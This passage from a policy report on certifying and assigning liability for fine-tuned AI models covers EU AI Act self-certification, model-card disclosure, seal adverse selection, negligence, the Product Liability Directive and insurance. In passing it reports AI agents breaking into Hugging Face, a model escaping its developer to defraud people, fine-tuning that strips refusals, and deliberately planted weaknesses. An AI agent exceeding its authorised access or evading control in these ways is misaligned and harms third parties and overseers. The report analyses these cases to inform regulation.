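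None of this stops people from moving to a less careful site or passing files to each other directly. McKernon and colleagues would also require anyone who uses a frontier model to verify that it is on the register, and would fine developers a percentage of their annual turnover for failing to comply. For customised models, the duty on customers would be more useful than the fine, because a company that wants to sell to schools would then have to get a certificate. A percentage fine would not deter an anonymous hobbyist with no turnover, and someone who fine-tunes a model in private to attack others has no customers who would check it.

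## Self-certification

A developer can avoid a certifier's fees and queues by certifying its own model. The developer tests the model against a standard, records the results and signs a declaration that the model complies. An inspector may check the declaration later, but nobody has to approve the declaration before the model goes on sale.

The EU's AI Act relies on self-certification for most of the high-risk uses it lists, including education and employment. These duties have not started, so no company has to sign a self-certification declaration under the Act yet.

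### Internal control under the AI Act

Suppose the tutoring app began marking pupils' answers and so became high-risk. The company would then assess the app itself, using a procedure that Annex VI of the Act calls internal control:

1. It applies the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. If it follows an official European standard, known as a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers.
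2. It writes technical documentation on the app's purpose, the foundation model and how the company modified it, and the tests. The responsible staff date and sign the test reports.
3. It checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, that the documentation shows a compliant app, and that its actual development and monitoring match the documentation.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, by which it takes responsibility for compliance. It also adds the CE mark and registers the app in an EU database.
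5. It keeps the declaration and documentation for ten years.

The weak point of self-certification is the standard that companies certify against. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, postponed duties under the AI Act partly because the harmonised standards were late. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* points out that the Act requires providers to declare the accuracy users can expect but does not prescribe how to measure it. Without a detailed standard, two companies could sign the same declaration after very different tests.

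The company also decides first whether its system is high-risk. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a listed system can fall outside this category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The company must document this judgement and register the system, and an authority can ask to see its reasoning.

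National market surveillance authorities check products later. They can demand the documentation and training data, and order a company to correct or withdraw its product. The EU's AI Office supervises many systems whose maker also built the foundation model, but a company that customises someone else's model will normally answer to a national authority. The European Union cited delays in setting up the national authorities as another reason for postponing the rules.

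Schools would hold some of the evidence. Teichmann (2026) notes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that organisations using a high-risk system must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, monitor its performance and stop using it if it poses a risk. An inspector could compare the logs with the company's test reports.

### When an outside body takes part

For some systems, a notified body carries out the assessment. This is an organisation that a national authority has examined and officially reported to the Commission and the other member states. Only notified bodies may do this work under the Act, according to *Notification*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

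| System | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system that does not | Normally a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as education, employment and law enforcement | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
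| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product specifies, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Most other systems, including a tutor that only gives hints | Nobody | No such duty |

A notified body reviews the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can ask for more tests or run its own, and it returns for periodic audits. For a biometric system, its certificate lasts at most four years.

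Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products instead of using an outside assessor, provided they follow harmonised standards. Manufacturers may still do this when the product contains high-risk AI, but only if they also follow standards or specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI.

It is unclear how many bodies are designated under the Act as of December 2026. The European Commission's *Article 35* page says the Commission must publish a list of them and keep it up to date. DEKRA, a German testing company, announced in March 2026 that the Dutch accreditation council had made it the first laboratory accredited for biometric AI under the Act. Accreditation is evidence of competence, but a national authority still has to designate the body.

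An association of notified bodies for medical devices warned that too few organisations would be available to review AI devices (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). The Omnibus temporarily eases the shortage by letting some existing notified bodies for regulated products assess the AI in those products. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### Why the duty depends on the use

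None of these procedures applies to a fine-tuned model on its own. Teichmann distinguishes the company that fine-tunes a model from the one that builds it into a system and decides what the system is for. Often the same company does both, but the conformity assessment is part of the second role.

Different uses need different tests, even when the weights are identical. Teichmann argues that responsibility should depend on what each party can control and foresee. For instance, the maker of a foundation model can foresee that it might produce disinformation, but can't foresee every job that customers will give it. Jacobs and colleagues describe the aim as keeping the burden in proportion to the risk.

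As with any rule based on intended use, a model published without a stated purpose escapes assessment. The categories also miss some systems that have a stated purpose. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical software that informs decisions which could kill a patient. EU law puts such software in the highest risk class for medical devices but requires an outside assessment of custom-made devices only if they are implants. The AI Act treats AI in regulated products as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment, so this software falls outside that category.

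### What 300 model cards report

Model cards show what developers disclose voluntarily. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* surveyed 300 of the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face in October 2026, taking the top 100 and a random 200 of the rest. Four had no card.

| What the card reports | Random group (198 cards) | Most downloaded (98 cards) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation numbers | 144 (73%) | 48 (49%) |
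| Training settings | 129 (65%) | 33 (34%) |
| Results from more than one training run | 3 (1.5%) | 0 |
| How often training fails | 0 | 0 |

Of the 296 cards, 192 gave evaluation numbers, so a buyer could usually find a score but could not tell whether it came from the developer's care or from luck.

The survey is not evidence that developers are hiding failures. For half of the cards in the random group, training software automatically filled in a template with the settings and score of a single run. Many developers may have trained their model only once. One card also reported that a run with a different setting had performed no better than guessing, which the template does not require.

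The study recorded whether a model card contained evaluation numbers, not whether the numbers were correct or related to safety. It also did not measure developers' skill, since a developer can test a model thoroughly and publish very little.

They suggest adding failed runs to the automatic template, which would reach many developers at once. They doubt that developers will volunteer this information, because it makes their work look worse. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue more generally that a company that documents its weaknesses gives useful material to regulators, opposing lawyers and competitors, while a rival that says little avoids this risk. A compulsory form would reduce the disadvantage of being candid, because every company would have to answer the same questions.

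### The website seals that attracted worse sites

A voluntary label can mislead if untrustworthy companies are especially keen to have it. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found this pattern among websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer.

Edelman compared the membership lists of TRUSTe and a stricter rival, BBBOnLine, with safety ratings for about half a million popular websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, where Edelman served on the advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages each address received. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware.

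| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Here, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones.

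Complex sites can fail an automated test in more ways, so Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with forms or downloads. TRUSTe's members still did worse. The evidence in favour of BBBOnLine is much weaker. Its advantage in the table could be due to chance, and among the complex sites its members did worse, though again the difference was not statistically significant.

TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' assessments of themselves and charged up to $7,999 a year. One report found that it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything as a result. The share of untrustworthy members rose from zero among the first 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. To calculate these shares, Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested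 them.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that an average of 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements can be true even if the seal attracted worse sites, because the applicants that were certified may have been worse than average to begin with.

A better defence is that the seal and the ratings measured different things. Registering one address with Maxmoolah, a certified site, led to 485 emails a week, but TRUSTe's rules did not limit the number of emails. Some of the 50 untrustworthy sites may therefore have followed the rules, but visitors who took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general would still have been misled.

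### Designing a voluntary AI label

An AI label could easily have this same result. Suppose a label for school apps requires a fee and a questionnaire about the company's safety policies. A company with an unsafe tutoring app can complete the questionnaire as easily as any other, and if schools don't know the company, it has more to gain from the label than a well-known publisher does. Schools might also assume that someone had tested the app's answers.

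| Feature | Likely to repeat the TRUSTe result | Likely to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The company describes its own policies | Someone tests how the app behaves |
| Subject | Paperwork | The harms that buyers worry about |
| Complaints | The issuer handles them privately | The issuer publishes them and what it did |
| Bad members | Keep the label until they stop paying | Lose the label after a failed check |
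| Mistakes by the issuer | Cost it nothing | Expose it to claims for negligence |

Someone, preferably not the issuer, should also repeat Edelman's comparison by testing random samples of apps with and without the label. Reliably detecting a difference such as 5% versus 2.5% would require about 900 apps in each group. At an assumed $100 per automated test, that would cost $180,000. If apps with the label did no better, schools would know to ignore the label.

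Strict labels may struggle to grow, however. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. It had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Its less demanding reliability seal had about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy than privacy seal holders.

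A compulsory declaration avoids the selection problem because every company has to sign one. But it does not help a school choose between two apps unless the companies publish their results.

### When self-certification is credible

Speed is the clearest advantage of self-certification. The tutoring company could find a fault on Monday, retest the repaired model overnight and sign a new declaration on Tuesday, whereas a government review like China's can take months. The company would still pay for its own tests, but it would not pay a certifier's fee or have to send pupils' transcripts to anyone. It also knows better than most outsiders what questions eleven-year-olds ask and what spelling mistakes they make.

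A company that certifies its own model wants the model to pass, and it chooses the test questions. Its declaration is more credible if an inspector can repeat the test, so the company should keep the exact weights, instructions, questions and answers behind each declaration. Inspectors should also check some companies at random rather than rely on complaints, because users such as pupils and teachers may never notice the faults.

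Penalties must also outweigh what a company saves by cheating. For a company that cares only about money, this means:

chance of being caught × loss if caught > money saved

Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 million can save €10,000 by signing without testing. The Act caps the fine for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, except that small companies face the lower of the two. This company therefore risks a fine of at most €30,000. The fine alone would deter it only if the chance of being caught were more than one in three, which would take far more inspections than any authority is likely to carry out.

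Withdrawal from the market would be a stronger deterrent. If the company also lost €100,000 in profit because the authority banned its app, a chance of about one in 13 of being penalised would be enough to deter it. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the fine could reach €30 million, so even a one in 300 chance would outweigh a saving of less than €100,000.

Penalties do little about a company that runs a poor test in good faith. A free public test would help such a company, and inspectors could use secret questions to find companies that had tuned their models to the public test's questions.

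## Liability

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has an incentive to test its model even if no certifier or inspector checks it. If that incentive were strong enough, governments could leave customised models to the courts. Its strength depends mainly on how much money the company has and how bad the harm could be.

### Shavell's four conditions

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the usual framework for choosing between lawsuits and advance regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). In his framework, the choice depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. The table applies these to the mathematics tutor and to a modified model that helps someone kill thousands of people.

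| Condition | Liability works better if | The tutor | The mass-casualty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company understands its risks better than officials do | Mixed: the company knows its pupils, but may not know that fine-tuning weakened the refusals | Favours regulation: governments know more about weapons than a small developer does |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | Favours regulation for serious injuries, unless the company has insurance | Strongly favours regulation: even a large company might be unable to pay |
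| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can find out who harmed them | Favours regulation: a family may never learn what the app told their child | Mixed: investigators would try hard, but the modifier may be anonymous |
| Running costs | Harm is rare and testing everyone is expensive | Favours liability: courts deal only with apps that cause harm | Favours regulation if only a few very capable models need tests |

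*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, while direct regulation suits major hazards to health and the environment. The mass-casualty model belongs with the major hazards. Liability is also a poor fit for the tutor, even though its harms seem like ordinary accidents, because the company is small and has few assets, and its victims may never sue.

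### What a small company stands to lose

Suppose a company cares only about money and has no insurance. Its expected loss from harming someone is:

chance of harm × chance of a successful claim × the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller

Society's expected loss is the chance of harm multiplied by the full amount of harm. The figures below are invented and assume that the company has $300,000 and that half of all victims would sue and win.

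| | Injury to a pupil | Mass-casualty event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 1 in 200 | 1 in a million |
| Harm | $2 million | $10 billion |
| Society's expected loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Company's expected loss | $750 | $0.15 |

In the hypothetical budget for certifying the tutor, a round of automated tests and one day of an expert's time cost $865. If those tests were sure to prevent the injury, they would be well worth the cost to society but would save the company only $750. The threat of a lawsuit gives the company practically no incentive to prevent the mass-casualty event, although the expected harm is the same.

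Lawyers call a company that cannot pay damages in full "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that firms can be judgment proof as easily as individuals. A company can also make itself judgment proof on purpose by selling its riskiest product through a subsidiary with no assets. Companies care about their reputation and customers as well as money, so the formula probably understates how careful most of them would be.

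Regulation is also limited because officials know too little about each company's risks. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that neither regulation nor liability is enough alone and that using both is generally better. For example, a certifier could check an AI tutor's refusals, while the threat of a lawsuit would give the company a reason to deal with a trick that pupils discover after the check.

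### Negligence

In a negligence case, an injured pupil's family would have to show that the company owed the pupil a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, and that this caused the injury.

The duty of care is the easiest part to establish. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who customises a model must take reasonable precautions and monitor the result, whether or not the AI Act classes the product as high-risk. They expect European courts to borrow from the Act to decide what is reasonable. They also cite a 2013 German judgment that Google had to act once it knew its autocomplete feature had suggested defamatory search terms. If the same reasoning applies to customised models, the company could no longer plead ignorance once a teacher had complained about the tutor.

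A court may decide whether the company took reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. In the invented example, skipping an $865 test that would have prevented $10,000 of expected harm looks careless.

Causation is harder to prove. Even if the company never tested the tutor, the family has to show that a test would have found the fault. Suppose a reasonable test included 100 questions about self-harm. If the tutor answered 1% of such questions harmfully, the test would have had a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance would have been 26%, and a court applying the "more likely than not" standard might find for the company.

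Under negligence law, a company that takes reasonable care does not pay for the harm its product still causes. Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle*, a primer on American law, explains that a manufacturer with an acceptably low rate of defects therefore has no reason to consider injuries when deciding how many units to make. The same applies to a company whose AI tutor rarely gives a dangerous answer, even if it sells the tutor to a million pupils. Strict liability reduces this problem by making a company pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

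### Dividing the blame

The family may also sue the upstream developer, and a court would then have to decide whose work made the model dangerous. Hacker and Holweg propose testing both the original model and the customised one. If the original does not produce the harmful answer at a statistically significant rate, the customiser alone would be liable. If it does, the upstream developer would be liable. If the customiser made an existing problem worse, both may be liable.

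Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original would settle many cases. If the original gave harmful answers to 2 of 1,000 questions and the fine-tuned tutor to 30, the fine-tuning is plainly to blame. But somebody has to keep a copy of the original after the supplier retires it. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository of original models. A developer that did not deposit its model would be presumed at fault, though this would need new legislation.

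The test can also lead a court to blame the wrong party. The fragile models in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* gave safe answers until a single training step on harmless data made them dangerous. A court that only compared answers would put all the blame on the tutoring company, even if the upstream developer had built the weakness in deliberately. The court would need to know how the original model behaves after ordinary fine-tuning as well as before it.

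Companies often try to assign liability by contract. A supplier's terms might require the tutoring company to reimburse it for any claim, or cap what the supplier owes. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. Such terms can be fair between two large companies with lawyers, but a small tutoring company has to accept whatever the supplier offers and may end up responsible for faults it had no way to find.

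### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It expressly covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

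A tutor that went on sale earlier starts out under the old rules. But the Directive treats a substantially modified product as new from the moment of the change, so a major retraining in January 2027 could bring an older tutor under the new rules.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider who will use the product and what misuse can be expected from them, and the Directive mentions children specifically. An eleven-year-old asking a mathematics app about something other than mathematics is an obvious example of such misuse. A warning on the login page would not make an unsafe app safe.

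The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, though victims may have claims under other laws. A pupil could therefore claim if the tutor encouraged them to self-harm, but not if it taught them fractions wrongly and they failed an exam as a result. The tutoring company might argue that its app only supplied information, which the Directive does not count as a product. That argument seems weak for answers generated by software, but courts will have to decide.

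### Who counts as the manufacturer

Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes a manufacturer. The tutoring company would usually be liable even without this rule. It developed the app and sells it under its own name, so it is already the app's manufacturer, and the foundation model is a component.

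The Article 8 rule matters more to a business that sells a fine-tuned model on its own. Hacker and Holweg argue that whoever becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also become a new manufacturer under the Directive. On that reading, almost no one would count as a new manufacturer under the Commission's one-third guideline, though more would under Hacker and Holweg's own test. If no product safety law sets a threshold, the Directive treats a change as substantial when it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. Because this test does not depend on compute, it could cover someone who fine-tunes away a model's refusals on a laptop.

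The upstream developer's liability depends on what "control" means. A manufacturer keeps control over changes that it authorises or consents to, and it cannot escape liability by arguing that such a change introduced the defect later. A supplier that sells a fine-tuning service has presumably consented to fine-tuning. It is less clear whether a company consents by publishing weights under a licence that allows changes.

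| Situation | The modifier | The upstream developer |
|---|---|---|
| A company fine-tunes a model through the supplier's service and sells an app | Liable as the app's manufacturer | Probably liable too if the model made the app defective |
| A company downloads a commercially supplied model, fine-tunes it and sells an app | Liable as the app's manufacturer | Liable for defects in the model it supplied, less clearly for those that fine-tuning added |
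| A company builds its app on open-source software that volunteers published outside any business | Liable, even for defects in the original | Not liable |
| A hobbyist fine-tunes an open-source model and publishes it outside any business | Not liable | Liable only if it supplied the original commercially and the original was defective |

If both companies are liable, the family can claim the full amount from either. If the tutoring company is too small to pay, the family can claim from the supplier, which can then try to recover the money from the tutoring company. This gives the supplier a good reason to test its customers' models before deployment. No contract can limit what either company owes the injured pupil, although the two can agree how to share the cost between themselves.

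The last row leaves a gap. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-source model and gives it away may create more danger than any tutoring company, but is not liable under the Directive if the release is outside any commercial activity.

### Proof and defences

The family must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the European Parliament and Council made this easier. Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence such as test reports, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If technical complexity still makes the defect or its link to the injury too hard to prove, the family only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The family does not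 have to explain how the model works, and the company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A compulsory certificate could therefore matter in court even though the Directive does not mention one. If the law required the tutoring app to pass a safety test and the company skipped it, a court might well presume that the app was defective.

A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the company knew. After the published experiments on fine-tuning, a company could hardly claim that nobody knew fine-tuning on lesson transcripts might weaken a model's refusals. It might have a better defense if the defect were a well-hidden backdoor. The supplier of a component is also not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product, and suppliers will probably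 argue that their customers' fine-tuning caused the defect.

In the mass-casualty case, the attacker's crime would not reduce the liability of a company that sold a defective model. But the company could run out of money long before compensating thousands of families. The Directive allows governments to set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

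### National laws and the missing directive

Each EU country must pass its own law to put the Directive into effect, and several are late. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025, updated to August 2026) adds Croatia and Lithuania, and lists eight other countries that had published bills.

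Germany was one of the eight. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), an article on the German parliament's site, announced a vote for 8 October, and *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition, reports that parliament passed the law that week. Januschewsky (2026) found in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Januschewsky, who is about to release a self-built app, thinks the new liability rules matter more than the AI Act to small businesses that make software. Because the Directive does not apply directly, an Austrian family might have to rely on the old law for a while.

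The Directive also leaves ordinary negligence claims to national law, where the victim usually has to prove fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, then withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. That is a weak answer for fine-tuned models, since most of them fall outside the Act's main duties. In the interview podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses how difficult it is to assign responsibility along the AI supply chain. Since the Commission withdrew its proposal, that problem has been left to national courts.

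### American bills and cases

The United States has no federal law on liability for AI, so most cases depend on state law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would let people sue the developers of AI systems under a federal product liability law, and could treat a company that substantially modified a system as its developer. It does not appear to have become law.

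The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's survey of federal bills. This seems aimed at AI agents that damage someone else's property or computers. A pupil using the tutor may not count as a third party, and a fine-tuner may not count as a developer. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Altman raised the idea after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

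Recent lawsuits have mostly targeted companies that built their own models. Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November over the Hugging Face break-in, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

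After a teenager's suicide, his mother sued Character.AI, which runs a chatbot app, and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go ahead, including one against Google as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on how to divide responsibility between the two companies, and businesses that build on a supplier's model still have little guidance.

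### Certificates as a safe harbour

Dean Ball's plan for licensed private certifiers includes a safe harbour from lawsuits over other people's misuse of a model. Ball would not protect a developer if its model escaped from the developer's computers and started defrauding people. The tutoring company would probably gain little from the plan, because a tutor that gives a child dangerous advice has failed in normal use.

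The main objection is that a protected company has no reason to fix risks the test missed. Suppose certification removes 80% of the risk in the invented example. The remaining expected harm is $2,000 a year, and a $500 repair would eliminate it. A company that could pay any claim in full would expect to lose $1,000 in court, so it would make the repair. With complete immunity, it would save nothing by making the repair. A company with only $300,000 would expect to lose $150, so it would skip the repair with or without immunity.

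A safe harbour therefore does the most harm among companies with enough money to pay damages, where liability works best. It also gives small companies little reason to get certified. Complete immunity would be worth at most $750 a year to the uninsured tutoring company, while the full certificate in the earlier budget cost $14,795.

Supporters have several replies. Ball's exception for reckless or grossly negligent developers would apply to a company that ignored a fault it knew about, but not to one that avoided looking for faults. Ball also suggests that protection could weaken or disappear above a certain amount of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. That would preserve some incentive to prevent catastrophes, but harm to pupils would fall far below the limit. A certifier could also withdraw the certificate from a company that failed to repair known faults, but this works only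 if the certifier hears about the faults.

It would be better to limit liability protection to risks that the certifier tested. If a tutoring model's certificate covered only answers about self-harm, the company could still be liable for harm caused by the model's other answers. A government could also require certifiers to deposit money that victims could claim if the testing was careless. This would give certifiers a reason to look for problems that their standard questions miss.

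EU countries have little freedom to offer such protection. The Directive forbids national laws that exclude or limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, so a country could not give certified companies immunity for injuries the Directive covers.

### Certificates as evidence of care

A more modest option is to let the company show its certificate in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. Connecticut's pilot will allow this in some private lawsuits. The family could answer that the company had retrained the tutor since the test, or had ignored complaints from teachers. The company would still have an incentive to deal with new problems, because the certificate might not protect it from liability.

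This is probably the best arrangement for negligence claims, if courts learn what each certificate proves. Under strict liability the certificate would help less, because the court asks whether the product was safe, not whether the company was careful.

### Insurance

A small company that can't pay for the harm it causes has less incentive to prevent it, and insurance can restore that incentive. If the tutoring company were fully insured, its insurer would expect to pay $5,000 a year in claims (1/200 × 1/2 × $2 million) and would charge somewhat more than that. If the insurer gave a discount for testing, the company would pay a higher premium for skipping the tests, before any harm occurred.

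If a certificate removed 80% of the risk, the insurer would save $4,000 a year. That would justify the $865 round of tests but not the $14,795 certificate. Insurers of ordinary apps would therefore be more likely to ask for a cheap automated test than for a full review. They might need years of claims before they could tell which tests predict harm.

Few companies in this position would buy insurance voluntarily, because they would pay more than $5,000 to avoid an expected loss of $750. A government would have to require it, or schools could refuse to buy from uninsured companies. The Directive does not require insurance, but the Commission's later reviews must cover the availability of product liability insurance. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release aimed at insurance brokers, warns that the new law may leave gaps in businesses' existing policies, so companies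 that believe their AI products are covered have reason to check.

Insurance creates much less incentive to test a model that could cause mass casualties, because every policy has a limit. With a limit of $10 million, the insurer would expect to pay about $5 a year for a one-in-a-million event that did $10 billion of harm. It would have no financial reason to demand even the cheapest test, so a government that wanted such models tested would have to require testing directly.
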